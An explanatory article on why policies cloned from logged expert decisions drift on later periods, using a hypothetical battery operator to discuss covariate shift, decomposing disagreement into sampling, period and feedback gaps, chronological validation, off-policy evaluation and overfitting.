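# Why policies copied from logged expert data drift from the expert on later periods

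## Learning to copy an expert from a fixed record

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning that reproduces behaviour from examples. An algorithm fits a *policy* to a log of decisions made by an *expert*. The policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. The expert may be a person, a program or an industrial controller. It is called the expert only because the policy has to match it, so it need not be very good at the task.

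In many applications, the learner never gets any data beyond the log. Hospitals, for example, do not let a half-trained policy try treatments on patients. *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching* (Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar, 2020) calls this setting strictly batch. The learner gets recorded states and actions, but no rewards, no model of how the world responds and no chance to experiment. The simplest method is *behaviour cloning*, which fits the policy to the expert's recorded actions by ordinary supervised learning.

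Policies copied from a fixed record tend to match the expert better on that record than afterwards. *Drift* is the growth in disagreement with the expert from the training data to later use, and it has several sources. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) lists a limited set of demonstrations, noisy sensors, randomness in the environment and inconsistent experts, among others, and calls their joint effect covariate shift. Treating the sources separately is more useful because a longer log fixes some of them but does little for others.

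### A battery and its operator

A hypothetical energy company has a one-megawatt-hour battery that can fill or empty within an hour. For two years, an operator decides every hour whether to charge, hold or discharge, and the company logs each decision and its circumstances, producing 17,520 rows. The company trains a policy on this log and tests it on the third year, a *held-out period* of 8,760 hours not used in training.

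The *state* is the situation at the moment of decision, which here consists of the battery's charge, the current electricity price, the prices already published for the coming hours, the weather, the hour and the day of the week. The *action* is charge, hold or discharge. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in a given state, for example 0.80 for charging, 0.15 for holding and 0.05 for discharging. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The *horizon* H is the number of decisions in a run, which is 24 if a run is one day and 8,760 if it is the whole third year. The *reward* is the hour's income from electricity sold minus the cost of electricity bought and of wear on the battery.

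The *state distribution* describes how often each state occurs when a given policy is in charge:

$$d_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

If the operator always has a full battery by five o'clock on winter weekdays, an empty battery at that time has probability zero under the operator's state distribution, and the log contains no examples of it. The probability is above zero under a policy that sometimes fails to charge the battery overnight.

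In a similar set-up, Yin, Tanjavooru and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Control Policies from Heterogeneous Multi-Horizon Time Series*, cloned a battery controller for five industrial sites. They trained the policy on one year of data, used one more month to choose among versions of it (August 2015 to September 2016 in total), and tested it on the following year in 15-minute steps. Their expert was an optimisation program that calculated the schedule afterwards, with full knowledge of future demand, solar output and prices. No company could run such an expert live, which is a good reason to clone it. In the test year, the policy achieved between 62% and 77% of the savings of a schedule with perfect foresight, depending on the site.

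### Copying actions and pursuing rewards

Behaviour cloning chooses the policy's parameters θ so as to make the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible. For N logged decisions the objective is

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Suppose the operator charged in a certain hour. A policy that gave charging a probability of 0.80 scores log 0.80, or about −0.22, for that row, while one that gave it 0.05 scores about −3.0. The logarithm therefore penalises confident mistakes heavily. When the action is a quantity, such as a number of kilowatts, the usual choice is to minimise the squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's, as Yin and colleagues do. This is equivalent to maximising the log-probability of the expert's action if the policy's output is the centre of a bell curve of fixed width, because that log-probability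 falls with the square of the action's distance from the centre.

This objective does not take money into account. *Batch reinforcement learning*, also called offline reinforcement learning, starts from a log that includes rewards and looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward, so it may deliberately depart from the expert. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a simple method between cloning and batch reinforcement learning, which ranks the recorded trajectories by total reward, keeps the best few per cent, and clones only those. The energy company could clone only the operator's most profitable days. However, a day can be profitable because the operator was clever or because prices happened to swing widely, and the ranking does not distinguish the two. More ambitious methods estimate the value of actions that the expert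 rarely or never took, which introduces other errors.

Disagreement with the operator in the third year shows how far a cloned policy has failed, because its task is to copy the operator. A policy trained by batch reinforcement learning may disagree because its action is better, or because training misestimated the value of an action with little data in the record. The disagreement alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

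### A short history

In 1988 a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University steered a converted van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau, in *ALVINN*, trained it on 1,200 simulated road images rather than a log of human driving, but warned that a network learning from real driving would also need examples of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake. Three years later the network learned from a human driver in about five minutes. Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), created the missing examples by shifting each camera image sideways into 14 further views and correcting the steering direction for each. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that because a policy influences its own future inputs, the bound on its shortfall grows with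 the square of the horizon. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, addressed this with DAgger, in which the expert labels the states that the learner reaches. This requires an expert who is still available, so it cannot be done with a fixed log alone. From 2018 researchers also applied deep networks to batch reinforcement learning, where the main problem was wrong estimates of the value of actions missing from the data. Behaviour cloning is now standard, and according to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), imitation learning is a core component in training the large models that control robots, often in combination with reinforcement learning.

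### Why ordinary supervised learning theory does not cover the case

The usual guarantees for supervised learning require training and test examples to be independent draws from the same distribution. If they are, a low error on enough unseen examples means a low error in use. The battery log violates this requirement in more than one way.

Consecutive rows are not independent. A cold, windless week contributes 168 hourly rows, but they are all from a single example of such a week. If hourly prices have a correlation of 0.9 from one hour to the next, and it decays geometrically over longer gaps, the average of 17,520 prices is only about as precise as the average of 920 independent ones. As Santana notes, the cloning objective ignores this dependence within a trajectory because it multiplies probabilities as though each pair of state and action were a separate draw. The effect appeared during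 training in Pomerleau's van, where the network received so many similar images on a long straight stretch that it could forget how to take curves. Shuffling the rows before training, which is now routine, largely prevents this forgetting. It does not add information, so a log of two winters still provides only two examples of winter.

The third year may also differ from the first two because fuel prices jump, a new tariff comes in, the company adds solar panels, or the operator changes habits after a bad month. Even a large amount of data from the training period can't guarantee that the copied policy will match the operator under conditions absent from that period.

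The last difficulty is peculiar to decisions in sequence. A photograph stays the same whatever label a classifier gives it, but a battery that did not charge at three in the morning is empty at five in the afternoon. The notation of Jarrett and colleagues makes the point compactly. With ℓ for the disagreement between policy and expert in a given state, and π_E for the expert's policy, imitation ought to minimise

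$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi}}\big[\ell(\pi_E(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid s))\big]$$

where the states come from the policy's own state distribution. Behaviour cloning replaces that distribution with the expert's, because only the expert's states are in the log. The two coincide if the policy copies the expert perfectly. Otherwise a mistake can lead to a state for which the log has no answer, where the next mistake is more likely.

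Gammelli and colleagues, like Santana, use *covariate shift* mainly for this last effect. The term also covers any other change in the states that occur, as long as the correct action in each state stays the same. For example, an unusually cold winter can cause covariate shift even if the policy's actions don't.

### Inputs the policy affects and inputs it does not

The battery's state includes its charge, the weather and the electricity price. The policy's actions affect only the charge, as long as the battery is too small to move the market. Models of energy storage generally make this distinction explicit. In the heat store that *Reinforcement Learning Methods for the Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) describes, the controller changes the storage temperature but not the wind speed or the electricity price. *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control* (2019) describes a battery whose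 stored energy depends on the decisions, while wind power, demand and price do not.

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, write the state as a pair (x, ξ), with x for the part that actions influence and ξ for the rest:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, \xi_{t+1}), \qquad \xi_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid \xi_t)$$

The action appears in the first expression but not the second. For the battery, x is the charge, ξ is price and weather, and f is simple. It adds the energy charged to the old charge and subtracts the energy discharged, accounting for losses and the limits at empty and full.

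Prices and weather in the third year would have been the same whoever ran the battery, so the company can replay them against a simulated battery to see how any policy would have performed. Liang and colleagues use the same fact to evaluate every possible policy on one recorded sequence of outside events, provided that f and the reward are known. Such replay is harder in driving, where nearly everything in the camera image depends on where the vehicle has steered, and in medicine, where the patient's condition depends on earlier treatment in ways that nobody can write down as a short formula.

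A replay gives the policy's profit, but measuring its disagreement with the expert also requires knowing what the expert would have done at charge levels the expert never had. A program like that of Yin and colleagues can provide this by solving the problem again from any starting charge, but a human operator's log does not contain this information.

The division also helps to locate the source of drift. Yin and colleagues replaced one outside input at a time and ran the policies on the simulated battery without retraining them. With a solar profile from another place and year, a policy trained at a site with frequent and varied battery use still reached 62% to 68% of the perfect-foresight savings, compared with 77% on its home data. A policy from a site where the battery had less to do fell to between 4.5% and −7.6% when the substituted solar output was also scaled down. Neither policy could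 influence the input that changed, but the loss may not come entirely from that input, because each policy's decisions also affected the charge levels it faced later. Those levels differed from the expert's even on the ordinary test data, where the battery was at its upper or lower charge limit in 16% of steps under the policy and 10% under the perfect-foresight schedule.

Those limits can also erase the effect of earlier mistakes. If the policy's battery and the expert's both fill up tonight, they start tomorrow with the same charge, whatever the policy did wrong today. A van that has left the road has no similar limit to bring it back.

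### Agreement and performance

A policy can agree with the expert on most decisions and still do much worse. Suppose that on one day the operator buys a megawatt-hour for €40 at three in the morning to charge the battery, sells it for €200 at six in the evening, and holds in all other hours, for a gain of €160. A policy that copies 23 of the 24 hourly decisions but holds at six in the evening agrees with the operator 96% of the time. It ends the day €40 down, with the battery still full after the evening price peak.

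Another policy charges at two o'clock instead of three, at the same price, and otherwise matches the operator. It differs from the operator in two hours, so its agreement is lower, at 92%, but it still makes the full €160. If the operator had sold too early, a policy that sold later at a higher price would differ from the operator and earn more.

Yin and colleagues report a real case of the first kind. During one October week at one site, the policy's power setting differed from that of the perfect-foresight schedule by an average of 1.32 kilowatts, on a battery with a maximum of 100, yet the policy made only about 72% of the schedule's savings. The average squared error was 9.82. Its square root, 3.1, is more than twice the average error, so the deviations were small in most steps and large in a few. A low average error is also easy to get at a site where the battery is often idle. Yin and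 colleagues point out that their objective gives every error the same weight, although an error costs more in an expensive hour than in a cheap one.

Whether to measure agreement or profit depends on the purpose. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, observe that some tasks call for the expert's exact trajectory, while in others a different path to a similar result is just as good. They add that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform its expert. A company that wants to reproduce its operator's judgement, for instance because auditors have approved it, should measure agreement. One that only wants the battery to make money should measure profit, and might weight each hour's error by the price, accepting a looser fit in the many hours when little money is at stake.

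## Measuring disagreement on a later period and separating its sources

Suppose the energy company finds that its policy disagrees with the operator in a third of all hours in the third year. Too few training days, a change in the electricity market, or a battery that the policy itself left empty could each produce that figure, so the company can't tell from it what to fix. Measuring the disagreement on four different sets of states helps to separate these causes.

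### Four averages and three gaps

The company trains the policy on most of the days in the first two years and then leaves it unchanged. Let the disagreement ℓ(s) be 1 if the policy's action differs from the expert's in state s and 0 if it matches. The four averages of ℓ differ only in the states they cover. The last column gives invented figures for the battery.

| Average | States | Invented figure |
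|---|---|---|
| D1 | the expert's trajectories used for training | 4% |
| D2 | other expert trajectories from the training period | 9% |
| D3 | expert trajectories from a later period | 21% |
| D4 | states that the policy itself reaches in that later period | 33% |

Subtracting neighbouring averages splits D4 into parts:

$$D_4 = D_1 + \underbrace{(D_2 - D_1)}_{\text{sampling gap}} + \underbrace{(D_3 - D_2)}_{\text{period gap}} + \underbrace{(D_4 - D_3)}_{\text{feedback gap}}$$

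With the invented figures, 33 = 4 + 5 + 12 + 12, and the drift is the 29-point difference between D1 and D4. The *sampling gap* of 5 points appears on ordinary days of the same two years, only because the policy did not train on them. Training on more days from those years would shrink it. The *period gap* of 12 points appears in the later period, while the operator is still running the battery. It combines changes in the market with changes in the operator's habits. The *feedback gap* of 12 points appears when the policy takes over and must act at charge levels that its own earlier decisions produced.

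The policy disagrees with the operator even on rows it trained on, so the remaining 4% is not drift. This disagreement may arise because the operator decides differently in identical circumstances, or because the policy is too simple to reproduce the operator's rule.

The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for every policy, but each gap may not be the effect of a single cause. A gap can be negative, for instance if the later year is unusually calm. The feedback gap also depends on which period the company measures it in. A policy that makes more mistakes in a new market will reach more unfamiliar charge levels, so running it on the old prices might give a feedback gap of 6 points instead of 12. The other 6 points would then come from the interaction between the new prices and the policy's own mistakes.

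### What each average requires

The log of the first two years is enough for D1 and D2 if the company sets some days aside before training. D3 needs a record of the operator's decisions in the third year, so the operator has to keep running the battery while the policy makes recommendations that nobody carries out. Every hour the policy receives the battery's actual charge, which its earlier mistakes have not affected.

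D4 requires a simulator or a real run to produce the policy's own states, and an expert who can say what to do in them. An optimisation program can do this for a simulated battery, but a human operator is harder to consult. The company could draw 300 hours at random from the simulated year and ask the operator what to do in each. If the operator disagreed with the policy in 33% of them, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±5 percentage points. The operator would have to answer without knowing how prices developed afterwards, and might still choose differently than in real operation.

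Comparing the policy's schedule with the operator's hour by hour can't replace D4, because the two batteries can hold different amounts of charge at the same hour. Suppose the policy fails to charge overnight and holds at six in the evening because its battery is empty, while the operator discharges a full battery. The schedules differ at six, but the operator would also hold with an empty battery. D4 therefore counts that hour as agreement and the failure to charge overnight as disagreement.

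### Measures of disagreement

The share of matching actions is easy to explain, but it depends on how often the expert takes the most common action. If the operator holds in 70% of hours, a policy that always holds disagrees with the operator in only 30% of hours, which is better than the invented D4. The measure also treats charging when the operator discharged as no worse than charging when the operator held.

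Log-likelihood, which behaviour cloning maximises, penalises confident mistakes more heavily than near misses, but a single row can strongly affect the average. If the policy gave zero probability to even one recorded action, the average is minus infinity.

Both measures have trouble when several actions are equally good. Suppose prices at two and three in the morning are the same and the operator in effect tosses a coin between them. A policy that has learned this habit perfectly gives each choice a probability of one half, and still matches the operator only half the time. A divergence between the two action distributions would correctly be zero. The most common one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

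$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \pi_E(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_E(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

The company can't calculate this divergence directly because it needs the operator's probabilities, and the log contains only the action taken. Log-likelihood is a partial replacement, because the average negative log-likelihood equals the divergence plus a term for the operator's randomness. That term is the same for every policy on one set of states, so log-likelihood ranks policies correctly there, but the term can change between periods. If the operator becomes less consistent in the third year, log-likelihood falls even for a policy that reproduces the operator's probabilities exactly, and the company may mistake this for an error in the policy.

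For actions that are quantities, the usual measure of disagreement is absolute or squared distance. This goes wrong when the good actions lie far apart. If the operator, in the same situation, charges at 100 kilowatts half the time and discharges at 100 kilowatts the other half, a policy that does neither has the smallest average squared error, even though the operator is never idle in that situation.

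The company can also compare outcomes. The share of time the battery spends at each charge level will reveal a policy that tends to leave it empty, but not one that fills and empties it at the wrong hours. Return, the total reward of a run, reflects the cost of bad timing. It does not reveal a policy that earns the same money in a way the operator would never choose, and it depends on what the company counts in it. The savings Yin and colleagues report leave out battery wear, so they measure wear separately. At one site, a controller trained by reinforcement learning used up 2.43% of the battery's health in the test year, compared with 1.70% for the cloned policy. The company also needs a rule for energy left in the battery at the end. *Emissions and electricity costs of residential PV-battery systems* (2026) charges a policy for refilling the battery if it ends the day with less energy than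 it started with, and gives no credit for a surplus.

Even two measures of return can disagree. Nguyen, Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework*, compared four variants of a currency-trading strategy on 2025 prices. One had the highest Sharpe ratio, which is average return divided by its variability, and another had the smallest fall from a previous peak. Wright (2026), in *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions*, describes how a forecast can improve on error measures and still lead to worse trading, because a small change in its confidence can trigger many more trades, each with a cost.

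For the decomposition, the company has to use the same measure in all four averages. Action match or distance is the practical choice because each needs only one answer from the expert per state. The company should report return alongside these averages as a separate result.

### Dividing the log

How the company splits its rows determines which average it measures. Splitting at random by hour is the simplest method and the most misleading. If one hour in ten goes to the test set, 99% of the test hours have an adjacent hour in the training set with nearly the same weather, prices and charge, so the result will be closer to D1 than to D2.

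Setting aside whole trajectories gives D2. The battery's log is one unbroken run, so the company has to divide it into segments. Week-long segments are safer than day-long ones because a cold spell can last several days. Training on the first two years and testing on the third gives D3.

*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) shows how much this choice can matter. It evaluates models that predict how long lines of code survive before a programmer removes them. The score is concordance, the share of comparable pairs that a model puts in the right order, and random guessing scores 0.5. Splitting the lines by file gave 0.83, splitting them by commit (a set of changes saved together) gave about 0.75, and predicting forward in time gave 0.72. Lines from one commit tend to survive for similar lengths of time, and a split by file can put some in the training set and others in the test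 set, much as a random split does with the hours of one cold evening. Most of the fall in the score, about 0.08 of 0.11, therefore came from separating related lines, and the rest came from the passage of time.

A test on a later period must use data from after the training period, so holding out a past event is not enough. *Adaptive Reliability Reserves for Residential Battery Fleets* (2026) trains a controller for home batteries on dates from 2019 to 2023, excluding any interval that overlaps certain named storms, and then tests it on those storms. The study does not count these as chronological tests, because the controller also trained on dates after the storms. Its chronological tests use data from Houston in 2024, 2025 and part of 2026, and from Dallas–Fort Worth and San Antonio in 2024.

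The period gap is meaningful only if D2 and D3 cover similar seasons. If the held-out weeks come from the whole year and the later period is January to March, the gap will include the ordinary difference between winter and the rest of the year. Yin and colleagues avoid this by including at least one full calendar year in both the training and the test data.

### Walk-forward testing

A single chronological split gives one estimate of D3, while *walk-forward testing* gives several. The company trains on a window of time, tests on the stretch that follows, moves both windows forward and repeats. Nguyen and colleagues used this schedule for one of their variants:

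| Training window (2024) | Gap | Test window (2024) | Sharpe ratio in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January – 31 March | 1–5 April | 6 April – 30 June | 3.81 |
| 1 April – 30 June | 1–5 July | 6 July – 30 September | 1.36 |
| 1 July – 30 September | 1–5 October | 6 October – 31 December | 6.20 |

Nguyen and colleagues narrowed down the settings on data from 2022 and 2023. After the 2024 tests they fixed the final settings and ran the strategy on 2025, where its Sharpe ratio was 2.34. The days in each gap belong to the next training window, which is harmless because a test only has to be separate from the window used to choose its own settings. They also reset the strategy before each test so no open position carried over. The equivalent for the battery is to start every test at a stated charge level.

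As the training window moves forward, it can expand to use more data, or it can keep a fixed length and drop old data from conditions that may no longer apply. Li (2026) proves in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* that whenever training precedes testing, the smallest training set and the tested period, each as a share of the record, add up to at most one. A company with three years of data could train on the first year and test on the remaining two in eight quarterly steps, expanding the window each time. The training sets would average 22.5 months, but the policy it finally installs would train on all 36, so the tests would probably understate that policy's performance somewhat. D2 and D3 should also come from one trained policy, because otherwise the period gap would include the effect of different amounts of training data.

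Test data are no longer unseen once the company uses them to choose among policies. By Li's rule of thumb, the best of N candidates can then look better than it is by up to about √(2 ln N) standard errors, which is 2.4 for 20 candidates. The company therefore needs a separate period, between training and test, for choosing a policy.

### Overlapping windows, purging and embargo

A row in the log may span more than one time step. Its input can be the last three days of prices, and its target can be the next 24 actions if the policy plans a day at a time. The target of a row from 11 p.m. on 31 December is then almost entirely actions from the following year. If that year is the test period, training on the row shows the policy some of the actions it will be tested on.

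*Purging* removes training rows whose targets overlap the test period. Ye and Wanjiku (2026), in *Calibration Bets on the Past*, prevent the same overlap by assigning each row to the period in which its target ends. Their models forecast how much share prices will vary over the next five days. For each test year from 2018 to 2025, the models train on seven years of data and validate on the year just before the test. The 2018 test, for example, uses 2010 to 2016 for training and 2017 for validation. The inputs cover 64 days and may reach back across a boundary, because a forecaster in January would already have December's prices. The choice of companies can also leak information about the future. The data cover the current members of the S&P 500 share index, so they leave out companies that dropped out along the way, and a gap between periods does not correct for that.

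If the expert is an optimisation program with perfect foresight, its action on the last training day may depend on prices from the first test days, so information from the test period can leak into the training data. Running the program on the training period alone avoids this.

To measure the effect of overlap, Li generated 3,000 independent random returns and used a model to predict the sum of the next 20. Two neighbouring targets share 19 of their 20 returns, so their correlation is 0.95. The model looked up the most similar training row and repeated its target. When Li split the data randomly into five parts, the correlation between predictions and results was 0.32, although the true figure was zero. With five unbroken blocks it was 0.004. In a further test, Li excluded all training rows within a given distance of the test row. The false correlation fell from 0.34 with no exclusion to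 0.071 at four steps and 0.012 at ten. It depended on how close the nearest training rows were, not on how many came from the future.

The same problem appears in a milder form in real data. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, predicted daily temperatures with a neural network and cut the record into windows either before or after splitting it. Cutting the windows before the split made the error look up to 20.5% lower in a ten-part split. The difference was usually under 5% in a simple chronological split, which fits the explanation because windows have only one boundary to cross.

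Removing overlapping targets may not be enough, because a cold spell that begins in the test block can continue after it. An *embargo* therefore drops more training rows after each test block. The company needs one for D2, where held-out weeks have training data on both sides, but not for walk-forward testing, where no training data comes after the test. With 24-hour targets, a one-week embargo and ten test blocks, it would lose up to 10 × (24 + 24 + 168) = 2,160 rows, or 12% of the two-year log. The home-battery study uses no embargo after its storms, so the input histories of some training rows can include observations from a storm.

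Neither precaution turns D2 into D3. As Li points out, a policy trained on data from both sides of a test week has already seen that month's market, whereas a policy in use will not have seen the month it is working in. This is a flaw in an estimate of future performance, but D2's definition requires it, and comparing the result with a chronological test isolates the period gap.

### How certain a measured gap is

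An average over 8,760 hours looks precise. If the hours were independent, a D3 of 21% would have a 95% interval of about ±0.9 points. In fact disagreements come in runs, because whatever confuses the policy at noon is usually still there at one o'clock. The variance of the average is then larger by the factor

$$1 + 2\sum_{d \ge 1} \rho(d)$$

where ρ(d) is the correlation between disagreements d hours apart. If it is 0.9 at one hour and decays geometrically, the factor is 19 and the interval grows to about ±3.7 points. Wright likewise rejects intervals that assume independence for losses recorded over time.

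Block resampling accounts for these runs without a formula for the correlations. The company cuts the third year into 52 weeks, draws 52 of them at random with replacement, and calculates the average disagreement. It repeats this a few thousand times and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing single hours would break up the runs and make the interval too narrow again. The blocks have to be longer than a typical run, but not so long that only a handful remain. If a log consists of separate trajectories, such as patients or car journeys, the blocks are whole trajectories.

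For the feedback gap, the company should draw the same weeks for D3 and D4. Both are measured at the same prices, which cancels out much of the variation between weeks. The period gap is harder to measure precisely because D2 and D3 come from different weeks and their uncertainties add up.

Repeating the training does not replace resampling, because it measures only the variation due to chance in training. Yin and colleagues trained each policy from ten random starting points and tested every run on the same year. The standard deviation of the savings across those runs was at most 4.4 percentage points.

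Resampling weeks has a similar limit, because all of them come from one year, with one set of fuel prices and one winter. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (Graziano, 2026) tests a strategy that profits when the share prices of PepsiCo and Coca-Cola return to their usual relation after moving apart. In walk-forward tests, its Sharpe ratio was 2.14 in 2020, −0.07 in 2021 and −0.50 in 2022. A final version with settings from 2018 to 2023 then lost about $28,000 of its $100,000 on a single trade. Graziano links the success of 2020 to the extreme price swings at the start of the pandemic. The later figures are rough because there were few trades after 2020, but resampling weeks from 2020 alone would not have revealed the decline.

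Generating more cases from the same period does not help measure disagreement on a later one. *Emissions and electricity costs of residential PV-battery systems* trains on 14,000 scenarios from one month and tests on 10,000 from the next, in three seasons, so it observes only three changes from one month to another. The remedy in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* is to test forward from several cut-off dates and report the spread of the results. Even this method covers only conditions that occurred in the record. Li shows that two processes can produce identical results in the tested part and differ in the rest, so no calculation on the tested part can distinguish them.

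### Estimating return from logs alone

Where a simulator is missing and a trial run would be dangerous, researchers try to estimate a policy's return from the expert's log. This is *off-policy evaluation*. The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded decisions that the new policy would make more often:

$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \rho_t^{i}\, r_t^{i}, \qquad \rho_t^{i} = \prod_{j=1}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_j^{i} \mid s_j^{i})}{\pi_E(a_j^{i} \mid s_j^{i})}$$

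Here n is the number of recorded trajectories and r is the reward. If the policy is twice as likely as the operator to discharge in some state, the income that followed a recorded discharge there counts double. The weight is a product over all decisions so far, because each helped bring about the present state.

The method requires the expert's action probabilities, which a human operator's log does not contain. The expert must also have some chance of taking every action the policy might take. An optimisation program that always gives the same answer in the same state fails this condition wherever the policy might choose a different action.

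The weights also become more variable as the horizon grows. Suppose that in every hour the operator takes the usual action with probability 0.8 and an alternative with probability 0.2, while the policy's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Each hour multiplies the weight by 1.125 if the operator takes the usual action and by 0.5 otherwise. The average factor is 1, so the estimate is correct on average, but the average squared factor is 1.0625. If the hours are independent, the average squared weight after H hours is 1.0625 to the power H. That is 4.3 after a day, about 26,500 after a week, and a 231-digit number after a year. A typical week has a weight of about 0.0006, although the mean is 1, so the estimate depends almost entirely on weeks so rare that the log may not contain any.

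The variance of importance sampling grows rapidly with the number of decisions, which researchers call the curse of horizon. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which the variance is 2.8 for 4 decisions, 256 for 16 and 5.8 billion for 64. An estimate from 100,000 simulated runs was wrongly smaller for 64 decisions than for 32, because the simulation missed the rare runs that account for most of the variance. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), values often became too large for the computer's number format. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), importance sampling is limited to policies very close to the one that produced the data. It therefore works best when a clone hardly differs from its expert and there is little disagreement to measure.

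To avoid the long product, one can weight each state by how much more often the policy visits it than the expert does. This requires estimating those frequencies, and the recorded state must include everything that affects what happens next. Similar weights could turn the disagreements used for D3 into an estimate of D4 without asking the operator more questions. However, the estimate would cover only states that the operator also reached, and the feedback gap comes largely from states the operator did not reach.

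Reweighting estimates how the policy would have performed during the logged period, but a later period may differ. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar et al., 2022) notes that if conditions can change arbitrarily, past data may be useless for predicting future return. Some settings, such as public health, also provide only one history, because nobody can restart them to collect another. The paper's method estimates the policy's return in each past episode, then extrapolates the series, assuming that the way performance changes from one episode to the next stays fixed.

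## Overfitting to a limited set of demonstrations

The sampling gap, 5 points in the invented battery figures, has two main causes. The policy may have *overfitted*, meaning it learned peculiarities of its training days that other days do not share. The training days may also lack situations that came up on other days.

### Memorised actions

A large neural network can reproduce every action in a log, including those the expert chose more or less at random. Suppose that in some situation the operator charges 80% of the time and holds 20% of the time, for no reason visible in the data. A network that memorises the log ties each action to incidental details of its row, such as the exact temperature, and matches the operator 100% of the time in training. On a new day it repeats the action from the most similar recorded row. It then charges 80% of the time, but independently of the operator,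 so the two agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A policy that always charges in this situation would agree with the operator 80% of the time on both old and new days. The memorising network's agreement is therefore 20 points higher than this policy's in training but 12 points lower on new days. An expert with perfect foresight gives the network even more to memorise, because the expert's actions depend on future prices that the policy can't observe.

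Memorisation does not always ruin a policy. *Diffusion policies*, which are common in robotics, turn random noise step by step into a sequence of actions, guided by camera images. He and Liu (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, argue that with few demonstrations these policies in effect memorise a lookup table. Even when the input was a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy produced an action sequence from the training data. He and Liu then built an actual lookup table, which finds the training image closest to the current one and replays its recorded actions. On relatively small datasets, it performed as well as the diffusion policy with 0.34% of the computing time and 0.85% of the memory. Replaying memorised actions works as long as each new situation closely resembles a recorded one.

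### Many rows, few independent examples

Neighbouring rows in a log are not independent, so a policy can learn much more from one log than from another with the same number of rows. Suppose two logs each hold 50,000 decisions, one with 1,000 decisions on each of 50 days and the other with 10 on each of 5,000 days. Each day independently has a 2% chance of a grid restriction that lasts all day. The company already knows the operator's rule for ordinary days and has two candidate rules for restricted days, so one restricted day in the log is enough to show which is right. The probability that the log contains no restricted day is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, for the 50-day log and about 10⁻⁴⁴ for the 5,000-day log. Recording more decisions per day does not change these probabilities, because a restriction applies to all of a day's decisions or to none of them.

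Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give a general bound. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the expert's rule is one of |Π| candidate policies. A candidate that reproduces the whole log will disagree with the expert on new trajectories in some share L of decisions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$L \lesssim \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

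where n is the number of trajectories and ≲ leaves out a constant factor. The number of decisions per trajectory does not appear. Because decisions within a trajectory depend on one another, longer trajectories do not improve the bound, even with only two candidates. For a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.34 for 50 days and 0.0034 for 5,000.

The bound covers the worst case, in which a single fact can decide a whole day. In a milder case, the policy's disagreements at any two moments of the same day have a correlation of ρ = 0.1. For estimating the average disagreement, the log is then worth this many independent decisions:

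$$\frac{nH}{1 + (H-1)\rho}$$

The result is 496 for the 50 long days and 26,316 for the 5,000 short ones. Recording the 50 days at finer intervals could not raise the first figure above n/ρ, or 500. Long days are more useful for learning how the operator responds to things that vary within a day, such as the hourly price.

### Situations missing from the log

Suppose the grid company asks for emergency power at six in the evening on one day in 500. A two-year log then has a 23% chance (0.998⁷³⁰) of containing no such evening. Two battery operators might make the same decisions on all other evenings but differ in an emergency, when one discharges and the other holds. If no emergency occurs, their logs are identical, so any policy trained on that log will disagree with at least one of them in an emergency, however good the algorithm. To do better than guessing, the learner needs an assumption,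 for example that an emergency calls for the same action as a very high price.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, turn this argument into a bound for problems with a finite number of states |S|. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state at the same time step, a clone that copies every recorded action can go wrong only in states that the log does not contain at that step. The total probability of those states is the *missing mass*. A state with probability p is absent from N independent trajectories with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the expected missing mass is

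$$\sum_{s} p_s (1-p_s)^N \;\le\; \frac{|S|}{eN}$$

with e ≈ 2.718. The inequality holds because p(1 − p)ᴺ is largest when p is about 1/N. If there were ten kinds of emergency, each occurring on one day in 500, the expected missing mass after two years would be 0.46% of evenings, close to the bound of 0.50%. After eight years it would be 0.006%, but by then situations that occur about once in eight years would matter more.

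The company can estimate the missing mass without knowing these probabilities. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of situations that occurred exactly once, divided by N. If three kinds of emergency have each occurred on only one evening, the estimate is 3/730, or 0.4%.

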